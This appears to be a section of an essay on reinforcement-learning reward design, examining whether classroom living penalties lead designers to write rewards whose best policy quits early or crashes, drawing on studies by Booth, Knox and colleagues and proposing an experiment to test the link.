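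Courses don't hide the dangers of the living penalty, but a student can see the failure in one example without learning to look for it in other tasks. The −2.0 on Berkeley's slide is twice the size of either exit reward, which could suggest that only a very large penalty causes trouble, but even a penalty of 0.04 is too large on a long enough task. A student can also answer the DiscountGrid question by trying settings until the correct arrows appear, without calculating a threshold.

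Textbooks may not fill this gap. Knox and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto devote only four paragraphs to designing a reward when the designer doesn't already have a measure of performance.

### How experts design a reward

The best evidence on whether designers check their rewards comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues. They surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 other people design one. The 30 came from four US universities and had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth.

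The task took place in a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. One participant considered being both hungry and thirsty the worst state and being neither the best, and assigned them −1 and 1. Being only hungry earned 0.3, and being only thirsty earned −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stand by the water and drink forever. An agent that does this stays hungry, but if it is thirsty about a tenth of the time, it earns roughly 0.17 per step, while a trip to distant food risks many steps at −1.

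This participant had ranked the states sensibly but hadn't added up the rewards. According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants compared the states this way, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Finding a break-even penalty requires the same kind of addition, so these results indirectly support the third step.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Longer journeys can also make a living penalty unsafe, so a designer who tests only short journeys could miss either problem.

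Of the participants, 97% added rewards beyond the simple one for not being hungry, even though the available algorithms could learn from that reward alone. Some also relied on folklore, including one who had heard that scaling the rewards was "pretty important". A habit of penalizing every step could spread the same way, although this example was about scaling.

The experiment can't show how many designers would overlook an early exit, because every episode lasted exactly 200 steps and the agent had no way to end one early. Someone can also know about the problem and still teach the convention. Scott Niekum, who co-wrote the study, taught the Massachusetts course that uses Berkeley's slides.

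### Driving rewards that favour a crash

If the fourth step is right, rewards written by different people will have the same fault. Knox and colleagues tested reward functions for one such fault by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could score gave the crash a higher return.

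Their appendix gives the returns, based on assumptions about each route and speed and without discounting:

| Driving task | Penalty for time | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 0.1 every 0.1 seconds | −2,342 | −120 |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.01 every 0.2 seconds | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving around a roundabout | 0.1 every 0.1 seconds | 601.5 | −50 |
| City driving with a motion planner | Only for missing the desired speed | 174.8 | −3,711 |
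| Five other tasks | None | 501 to 532,980 | 0 to 25 |

The appendix lists −515.71 for the crash in the first row, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also matches the later calculations.

The two rewards that pass the test both have a living penalty. In the crowd task, the penalty would have to be about 22 times larger before crashing returned more than staying parked. At the intersection, it would have to be about 11 times larger with the usual limit of 20 seconds. The limit was 60 seconds when other objects blocked the car's view, and a penalty about 3.4 times larger would be enough in that case if crashing took the same time as under the 20-second limit.

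The roundabout reward fails because its collision penalty is too small relative to its speed reward, not because it has a living penalty. The car earns up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed and loses only 10 for a collision, so two-tenths of a second of driving can offset a crash. Without the living penalty, the crash would return 614 and staying parked would return 0.

In five of the other six failures, staying parked carries no penalty. The sixth, city driving with a motion planner, is closer to the mistake in this argument, because the car loses points for every second it stands still when it should be moving. Without that penalty, staying parked would return much more than crashing, about 2,290, mostly from a reward for keeping clear of other vehicles.

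Abouelazm and colleagues cite this research when they warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle might crash because the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Their warning reveals a second problem with the roundabout reward, though it doesn't explain most of the seven failures. A blocked car can't earn points for speed, and it loses 1 point per second while it waits. The penalty is 10 points for a collision but only 1 for leaving the lane, and both end the episode. A car that is blocked for the rest of the episode therefore does better by leaving the lane, if it has room to do so and more than about a second remains. The living penalty thus gives the car a reason to end the episode early, which the comparison between crashing and parking doesn't show.

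The two rewards that pass can still favor very dangerous driving. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Even under the stricter one, that rate was about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

Driving rewards written separately can share a fault. The usual fault is too much reward for movement compared with the penalty for a crash. It appears mostly in rewards without a living penalty, so this gives little support to the idea that living penalties taught in class cause the fault.

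It also doesn't show that the designers' mistakes were linked. If each designer independently had a 78% chance of making this mistake, about seven in nine would still make it. The classic test of independence in software is a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on the same million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The driving rewards were for different tasks, so a similar test would need many designers to write rewards for the same set of tasks.

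### Other ways to arrive at the same reward

Two designers can make the same mistake without having learned it from the same teacher. They may instead have picked it up from control theory. Engineers who work on planning and control usually minimize a cost, and time is an obvious cost to include. The mathematics of reaching a target in the least expected time existed long before Berkeley's slides. Someone with that training could add a living penalty without ever seeing a gridworld. The designers of the crowd task described their penalty as a measure of efficiency, which they could equally well have learned from control theory or in a class that taught the convention.

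Designers also borrow from earlier research in their own field. Five of the seven driving rewards that favour a crash use the same simulator, CARLA. The paper that introduced CARLA set the time limit for each trip to the time the route would take at 10 km/h, and two of the later papers use the same rule. One of those two also penalizes the car for overlapping the pavement or the opposite lane, as the CARLA paper does. Copying explains these similarities more directly than a course the designers may have taken years earlier.

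A copied reward can also fail in a new setting. Booth and colleagues tested thousands of reward functions on the food-and-water task. One worked much like a living penalty, giving −1 on each step when the agent was hungry or thirsty and 0.1 on every other step. They scored each agent by the number of steps it spent without hunger during training. Under this reward, the average score was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. Someone who copied the reward but changed the discount factor could get a much worse agent.

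Trial and error can also lead designers to the same fault. Eight authors told Knox and colleagues how they designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted the rewards until the agent behaved well enough. A large collision penalty can lead to the inaction trap, in which an untrained car learns not to move. A designer who sees this has a reason to reduce the penalty. If several designers have the same problem, they may all choose collision penalties that are too small, wherever they studied. This explains the driving results better than the classroom argument does.

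Trial and error should also catch some early exits, since an agent that keeps quitting is easy to notice. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But a designer can only correct problems that show up in testing. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies scored at least 75% on simulated walking and crawling tasks, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A designer who looked only at the scores would have kept them. A designer who never tested the roundabout car behind an obstacle wouldn't discover that it had an incentive to leave its lane.

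### How to trace a reward back to a course

No published study appears to trace a designer's reward function back to a particular course. An experiment could test the link directly by randomly assigning students to one of three versions of the same lesson:

| Version | What students learn |
|---|---|
| Living penalty | A gridworld with a penalty for every step |
| Goal reward | The same gridworld with a discounted reward at the goal and no penalty |
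| Living penalty with a check | The first version, plus an exercise in calculating the break-even penalty |

Several weeks later, the students would each write a reward for a new task with a bad exit. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) shows that this format is practical. Its participants designed rewards for grid navigation, some working on one environment at a time and others on all of them together. The new experiment should use both short and long grids, and its episodes must be able to end early, unlike those in the food-and-water task.

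The researchers would compute the best policy for each student's reward, then record whether the reward included a per-step penalty and whether the policy took the bad exit. Recording both would separate copying the convention from making the mistake. If teaching spreads the mistake, students who learned the living penalty without the check should make it more often than students in either of the other groups. If all three groups make the mistake equally often, the lesson probably isn't the cause.

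The experiment would need about 120 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in faulty rewards from 30% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. That would require a large class or several universities.

For tasks too large to solve exactly, researchers could use the measure proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which compares a reward function's ranking of behaviours with a person's preferences. The comparison would have to include runs that end early by quitting, since a reward function can rank every completed run correctly and still rank quitting above them all.

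A less expensive option would be to survey people who have published reward functions, asking where each per-step penalty came from, and to check their answers against earlier versions of the code. They may not remember, but the code could show whether they copied the number from another project.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with language models much sooner. They could ask a model to write rewards for the same tasks with and without Berkeley's slides in the prompt, then count how many rewards include a living penalty and how many have a best policy that ends the episode early. Students might respond to the slides differently than a model does.
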